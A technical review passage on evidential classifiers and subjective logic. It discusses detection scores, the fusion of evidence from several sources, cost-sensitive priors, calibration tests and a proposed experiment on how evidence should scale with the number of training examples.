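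## When a ranking is enough and when the amount of evidence matters

A classifier that passes unfamiliar inputs to a person only has to rank inputs correctly. If unfamiliar inputs get higher uncertainty than familiar ones, a developer can set a threshold between them, and it makes no difference whether a familiar input has evidence of 3 or 3,000. A ranking is also enough for withholding doubtful predictions. The amount of evidence matters when a program combines opinions from several sources or weighs an opinion against the harm a mistake would do.

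### What a detection score measures

Most detection scores for these methods are areas under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The curve plots the share of unfamiliar inputs above an uncertainty threshold against the share of familiar inputs above it, as the threshold varies.

Suppose three familiar inputs have total evidence of 60, 30 and 3, and two unfamiliar ones have 10 and 0. With two classes, the uncertainty masses are 0.03, 0.06 and 0.40 for the familiar inputs and 0.17 and 1 for the unfamiliar ones. As the threshold falls, the classifier flags one unfamiliar input, then a familiar one, then the other unfamiliar one, then the two remaining familiar ones. The ROC curve rises to one half, moves right by a third, rises to one and continues to the right edge. The area under it is 1/3 × 1/2 + 2/3 × 1, or about 0.83. Counting correctly ranked pairs, as before, gives the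 same result, five out of six.

Multiplying all the evidence by 100 changes the uncertainty masses to 0.0003, 0.0007 and 0.007 for the familiar inputs and 0.002 and 1 for the unfamiliar ones. Every pair keeps its order, so the area is still 0.83. Applying any strictly increasing function g to the uncertainty masses also leaves the area unchanged, because g(u) is greater than g(v) exactly when u is greater than v. This is why detection did not change when Carlotti and colleagues removed the sample size from their formula.

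A threshold of 0.1 flags both unfamiliar inputs before the change but only one afterwards, so a developer cannot keep the same threshold. They can use examples to choose a new one, such as a threshold that flags 5 per cent of familiar inputs.

Ranking by entropy is less stable, because the prior adds one to every parameter regardless of the scale of the evidence. If one input has evidence (3, 0) and another has (30, 20), their larger expected probabilities are 0.80 and 0.60, so the second input has higher entropy. Dividing all the evidence by 100 changes these probabilities to 0.507 and 0.52, so the first input then has higher entropy.

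### Three routes through a city

Kaplan and colleagues illustrate why the amount of evidence matters with an invented peace-keeping operation. A commander has to send medical supplies through a city. Route A crosses the territory of the Capulet faction, Route C crosses that of the Montague faction, and Route B follows the border between them and passes the central marketplace. The commander knows the attendance at each faction's civic centre, and a neural network classifies video from a marketplace camera as normal or violent.

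A Bayesian network links these observations to the safety of the routes. It specifies each variable's probabilities given the variables it depends on, such as the probability that Route B is safe when the marketplace is violent. The peace-keepers estimate these probabilities from 100 days of observations. Each estimate is therefore an opinion based on limited evidence, and the calculation includes that uncertainty in its results for the routes.

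The table gives the result for Route B when attendance at both centres is normal.

| Camera opinion: normal, violent, uncertainty | Belief in safe | Belief in danger | Uncertainty mass | Expected probability of safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95, 0, 0.05 | 0.91 | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.92 |
| 0, 0.95, 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.26 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 0.79 | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.86 |

With two outcomes, these uncertainty masses correspond to total evidence of about 98, 2 and 13.

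The camera opinion is equally confident in the first and second rows, but Route B's uncertainty mass is 24 times as large in the second. Violence at the marketplace is rare when attendance at both centres is normal. Under the true probabilities, which Kaplan and colleagues list but the commander doesn't know, about ten days in a hundred are violent, but only about 0.2 in a hundred have both violence and normal attendance at the two centres. The 100 observations therefore probably include no such day. So the classifier can be sure that the video shows violence even though the commander has almost no record of what happens on such days.

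The same effect is weaker for Route C. Its uncertainty mass rises from 0.03 to 0.09 when attendance at the Montague centre changes from high to normal, which happens on 17 days in a hundred under the true probabilities.

In the third row, the camera opinion is completely uncertain. Route B still has an expected probability of safety of 0.86, so a commander who had only that number might send the supplies with a light escort. But watching the video is worth the time, because finding out what is happening at the marketplace would move that probability to about 0.92 or 0.26. It would also move Route A's probability of safety to 0.91 if the activity is normal or 0.76 if it is violent.

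In the story, the commander's team finds people in the marketplace performing a synchronised dance that the network was not trained to recognise. Experts explain that two tribes perform it before attacking a common enemy, so the commander sends a heavy escort. If the classifier had instead given the dance the confident "normal" opinion in the first row, the team would have had no reason to investigate it.

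Kaplan and colleagues chose the three camera opinions by hand, and no network classified any video. Their example shows how uncertainty affects a decision, but it doesn't show that a trained classifier would be uncertain about the dance.

### Adding evidence from two sources

If the marketplace had a second camera, the commander would need to combine two opinions. The usual rule in subjective logic is cumulative fusion, which *Subjective Logic Encodings* (2025) uses to combine the judgements of several annotators. For opinions with beliefs $b_{1k}$ and $b_{2k}$ and uncertainty masses $u_1$ and $u_2$, it gives

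$$b_k = \frac{b_{1k}u_2 + b_{2k}u_1}{u_1 + u_2 - u_1u_2}, \qquad u = \frac{u_1u_2}{u_1 + u_2 - u_1u_2}$$

Substituting $u_1 = K/(E_1 + K)$ and $u_2 = K/(E_2 + K)$ turns the second expression into $K/(E_1 + E_2 + K)$, so the rule adds the evidence.

Suppose the first camera's classifier has evidence of 3 for normal activity and 1 for violence, and the second camera's has 2 and 18. The table shows what happens if the first classifier overstates its evidence tenfold.

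| Opinion | Evidence: normal, violent | Beliefs | Uncertainty mass | Expected probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First camera, correct | 3, 1 | 0.50, 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.67, 0.33 |
| First camera, overstated | 30, 10 | 0.71, 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.74, 0.26 |
| Second camera | 2, 18 | 0.09, 0.82 | 0.09 | 0.14, 0.86 |
| Both, correct | 5, 19 | 0.19, 0.73 | 0.08 | 0.23, 0.77 |
| Both, first overstated | 32, 28 | 0.52, 0.45 | 0.03 | 0.53, 0.47 |

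The overstatement changes the combined answer from violent to normal and lowers the uncertainty mass from 0.08 to 0.03. But if the first classifier overstates its evidence tenfold on every input, its own detection score does not change, so a benchmark that tests it alone cannot reveal the problem.

If both classifiers overstated their evidence tenfold, the total evidence would be 50 for normal and 190 for violent. The answer would still be "violent", but the uncertainty mass would be only 0.008.

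Subjective logic also has an operation called trust discounting, which increases the uncertainty of an opinion from an unreliable source. In its simplest form, it multiplies every belief by a trust factor and moves the remainder to the uncertainty mass. A factor of 0.7 corrects the overstated opinion above. But if the correct evidence were 30 and 10 and the classifier output 300 and 100, the right factor would be 0.96, so no single factor corrects a tenfold overstatement on every input.

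Cumulative fusion also assumes that the sources are independent (*A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, 2026). If two classifiers were trained on the same photographs, fusing their opinions would count each photograph twice. The result would not reveal the double counting, because uncertainty falls with every fusion, even when the opinions conflict (*Self-Assessment of Evidential Grid Map Fusion for Robust Motion Planning*, 2024). *Multimodal Learning with Uncertainty Quantification based on Discounted Belief Fusion* (2024) discounts beliefs and then averages them instead of adding evidence, and *Correlation-Aware Evidential Fusion for Trusted Multi-View Classification* (2026) corrects the evidence for correlation between sources before combining it.

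### Sources with different scales

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Independently Estimated View Uncertainties Comparable?*, study classifiers that receive several descriptions, or views, of the same object. Most such systems train a separate evidential network for each view and give more weight to the less uncertain views. Zhang and colleagues argue that training does not put the networks' uncertainties on a common scale. In a small experiment, changing only the depth of one network changed the amount of evidence it produced for the same input.

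Scaling up a network's evidence lowers its uncertainty mass without changing the proportions of evidence across classes, so the network with the larger scale gets more influence for no good reason.

To fix this, they add another network, a router, that takes all the views as input and sets a weight for each source. The combined evidence is the weighted average. Over eight datasets, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 18.2 percentage points, compared with 26.5 for the best earlier method. The router was also 0.91 points more accurate than the best alternative that kept the networks' own uncertainties, even when these were first calibrated or normalised.

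These gaps are still large. On the PIE dataset, the method classified 97.9 per cent of test examples correctly, but the gap was 52.5 points. With so few errors, nearly all of that gap must be underconfidence.

Another test multiplied each view's features by a random factor between 0.05 and 0.99. The router gave the best accuracy in nine of ten cases, but on a land-use dataset its accuracy fell from 80.5 per cent to about 64 or 65. The router learns weights that help predict labels, so one unit of its combined evidence need not correspond to one training example.

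The scale of the evidence also matters when combining classifiers that cover different classes. In *Risk-aware Classification via Uncertainty Quantification*, Sensoy, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) joined a CIFAR-10 classifier to a CIFAR-100 classifier by putting their Dirichlet parameters in one list of 110. For a photograph from CIFAR-100, the CIFAR-10 classifier has no correct class, so it has to output less evidence than the CIFAR-100 classifier. The joined classifier was 62.4 per cent accurate with ordinary networks and 73.5 per cent accurate after ten more passes of training with the 2018 evidential loss.

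This result is useful because ranking within each classifier would not have been enough. But Sensoy and colleagues used the same kind of network and training procedure for both classifiers, which probably made the two scales similar.

The reported ROC area for separating right answers from wrong ones by entropy was 0.782 for the evidential version and 0.323 for the ordinary one. The second figure is doubtful, because an area below 0.5 means that wrong answers usually had lower entropy than right ones, but the paper's averages show slightly higher entropy for wrong answers.

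### Weighing the cost of mistakes

Suppose sending an escort has a loss of 1 and an ambush without an escort has a loss of 10. The commander should then send an escort whenever the probability of danger is above 0.1. If the evidence is 3 for "safe" and 0 for "danger", the expected probability of danger is 1/5, so the commander should send one. If a classifier overstates the evidence for "safe" as 30, the probability falls to 1/32 and the commander sends the supplies without an escort.

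Sensoy and colleagues build such costs into the prior. Instead of adding one to the evidence for each class, their method adds amounts $\gamma_k(x)$, which a small extra layer computes for each input and which always sum to K:

$$\alpha_k = e_k(x) + \gamma_k(x), \qquad \sum_k \gamma_k(x) = K$$

Suppose there are two classes, wrongly choosing the first is harmful, and the layer outputs a prior of (0.2, 1.8). Adding evidence of (1, 0) gives parameters (1.2, 1.8), so the classifier chooses the second class even though all the evidence favours the first. Adding evidence of (30, 0) instead gives (30.2, 1.8), and it chooses the first.

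In the most successful version, the researchers trained the evidential network first, fixed its parameters, and then trained only the prior to reduce the expected loss. Another version learned by trial and error from the losses its choices caused.

For handwritten digits, the penalty for guessing too high was the square of the difference between the guess and the true digit, and the penalty for guessing too low was the difference itself. For CIFAR-10, the penalty was 1 for confusing two animals or two vehicles, 10 for calling an animal a vehicle, and 50 for calling a vehicle an animal.

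| Method | Cost, digits | Cost, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 9.23 | 11.39 | 72.1 |
| Cost-sensitive training | 7.47 | 4.92 | 72.3 |
| 2018 evidential method | 7.91 | 10.37 | 72.8 |
| Learned prior | 2.92 | 2.58 | 72.4 |
| Learned prior, trial and error | 3.02 | 2.85 | 73.6 |

The costs must be averages over misclassified images only. All the methods classified about 99.3% of the digits correctly, and the maximum cost of a mistake was 81, so the average over all digits could not exceed about 0.6.

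The learned prior made mistakes much less harmful without making them more common, but it helps only when the evidence is small. If the network outputs evidence of 100 for the wrong class, a prior whose values total ten cannot change the decision. Multiplying all the evidence by ten would not change any ranking by uncertainty mass, but the prior would overturn fewer decisions. The tests used only familiar kinds of image, so they don't show whether the harm from mistakes stays low on unfamiliar ones.

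### Classifiers built on language models

Hu and Khan trained text classifiers to assign low uncertainty mass to familiar text and high uncertainty mass to outside text. They report that this detected unfamiliar text better than earlier methods did. Varied real text worked as outside examples, but random strings of words didn't help.

Some methods estimate a large language model's uncertainty by sampling many predictions or running an ensemble, which is slow. *Toward Efficient Uncertainty in LLMs through Evidential Knowledge Distillation* (2025) trains a smaller student model to reproduce those predictions, with a Dirichlet distribution as its output. On several text classification benchmarks, the students had accuracy and uncertainty estimates comparable to their teachers' and took much less time per input. With one of the teachers, the Dirichlet student was also better calibrated than a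 student with softmax outputs.

The students' evidence reflects how closely the teacher's predictions agree, as in the bootstrap distillation of Shen and colleagues. That can be enough to choose which texts to send to a person. Before combining it with another system's evidence, a developer would have to establish what one unit of the students' evidence means.

*Beyond Semantics* (2026), a method for mental health prediction, uses prompts to produce three views of a text, which describe symptoms, emotions and patterns of thought. Since all three come from the same text, adding their evidence as if they were independent would count much of it three times.

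### Measuring whether the uncertainty is right

In *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model*, Ramirez Milian and Oosterhuis (2026) ran into this difficulty with an evidential model of how people click on search results. They simulated the clicks and so knew the true probabilities, but they still had to judge by eye whether the predicted distributions had the right width. They write that "there is no objective evaluation of epistemic distributions".

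Hoarau (2026), in *Can We Trust Our Models?*, proposes such an evaluation for problems with two classes. Take all the inputs for which a classifier outputs the same distribution over the probability of a cross, and let r be the share of them that are crosses. Hoarau calls the classifier epistemically calibrated if the average squared difference between r and a probability φ drawn from the distribution equals the distribution's variance. That average always splits into two parts:

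$$\mathbb{E}\big[(r - \varphi)^2\big] = \mathrm{Var}(\varphi) + (r - \bar\varphi)^2$$

The condition therefore holds exactly when r equals the mean $\bar\varphi$. This is stricter than ordinary calibration, which pools all inputs with the same mean. Suppose a classifier outputs (31, 31) for one group of inputs and (1, 1) for another of equal size, and crosses make up 70 per cent of the first group and 30 per cent of the second. The classifier passes the ordinary calibration test, because half of the pooled inputs are crosses, but it fails Hoarau's test on each group.

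However, the test does not check the width of the distribution. If half of each group were crosses, the classifier would pass, even if it instead gave (31, 31) to remote inputs and (1, 1) to boundary inputs. Hoarau proves a related result, that once the mean of a calibrated classifier's distribution is known, its spread gives no further information about the label. A classifier that overstates its evidence fails the test only if the overstatement moves the mean. Raising the evidence from (3, 0) to (30, 0) moves the mean from 0.80 to 0.97, but raising it from (3, 3) to (30, 30) leaves the mean at 0.5.

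Few inputs get exactly the same output, so Hoarau groups inputs with similar outputs and averages the error over the groups. On CIFAR-10, split into ten tasks that each separate one class from the rest, dropout and a related method had low errors, and random forests had the highest among the methods suited to the test. The main experiments don't include evidential networks. They include a nearest-neighbour method only as an illustration, because turning its uncertainty into a variance was artificial.

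*The Minimax Rate of Perturbed Second-Order Calibration* (2026) studies a condition that does test the width, by requiring the reported variance to match how much the true probabilities vary among inputs that get the same prediction. In its example, one set contains drawings that look equally like a vase and two faces, and another mixes clear vases with clear faces that the classifier cannot tell apart. The right probability is one half for both sets, but the variance should be 0 for the first and 1/4 for the second. A single label per drawing can't distinguish the sets, since half the labels are "vase" in each. Two independent labels per drawing can, because people would agree on the clear drawings and often disagree on the ambiguous ones. The condition still doesn't test whether the variance reflects the number of similar training examples.

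### A direct test of the 2018 goal

A researcher could test the goal directly by changing the number of training examples of one class in one region and leaving everything else alone:

1. Fix a region of the input space, a set of test inputs inside it and the rest of the training set.
2. Put 30 circles in the region and add 0, 3, 30 or 300 different crosses.
3. Train a new classifier for each number of crosses, with the same number of training steps and several random seeds.
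4. Record the evidence for each class at the test inputs, and at others far from the region.

The evidence for crosses should rise in proportion to their number, while the evidence for circles, and all the evidence elsewhere, should stay the same. The penalised cross-entropy loss leads to a quite different prediction because it fixes the total evidence, which is 30 in the table.

| Crosses added to 30 circles | Goal: evidence for crosses, circles | Penalised cross-entropy |
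|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 30 | 0, 30 |
| 3 | 3, 30 | 2.7, 27.3 |
| 30 | 30, 30 | 15, 15 |
| 300 | 300, 30 | 27.3, 2.7 |

Under this loss, adding crosses reduces the evidence for circles, even though no circles have been removed. A constant scale error would be easy to correct, because it would multiply every number in the middle column by the same factor.

It is unclear whether anyone has run this test. The closest published experiments, such as those by Shen and colleagues, vary the size of the whole training set. *JUCAL* reports that with more data, its estimate of epistemic uncertainty fell and its estimate of aleatoric uncertainty rose slightly. *Courtroom Analogy* (2026) also found that its method's estimate of epistemic uncertainty fell as the subset of CIFAR-10 grew, but cautions that this does not make the predicted distribution correct.

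*Calibrated and uncertain?* (Grefsrud, Buanes and Blaser, 2025) compared six methods on two overlapping classes in the plane, with between 250 and 10,000 training examples. It measured uncertainty by the standard deviation of the predicted probability. As the training set grew, the average standard deviation over the test points fell or stayed level for five of the methods but rose for the 2018 evidential method. One possible reason is that a network can fit the individual labels in a small training set but has to fit the overlap between the classes in a larger one, and the 2018 method's penalty then reduces its evidence. At points very far from the data, the evidential network's standard deviation was close to zero, whereas a flat distribution over probabilities from 0 to 1 would give 0.29.

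The local test would take little computation on artificial data like theirs. With photographs, a researcher could train a classifier on CIFAR-100's 20 broad groups of classes and vary the number of maple photographs from 0 to 500, leaving the other trees unchanged. Some photographs of other trees would also count as similar to a maple, so the evidence for "tree" might not start at zero. To count these similar photographs, the researcher would have to fix the feature space before changing the data, because retraining the features could change which photographs are neighbours.
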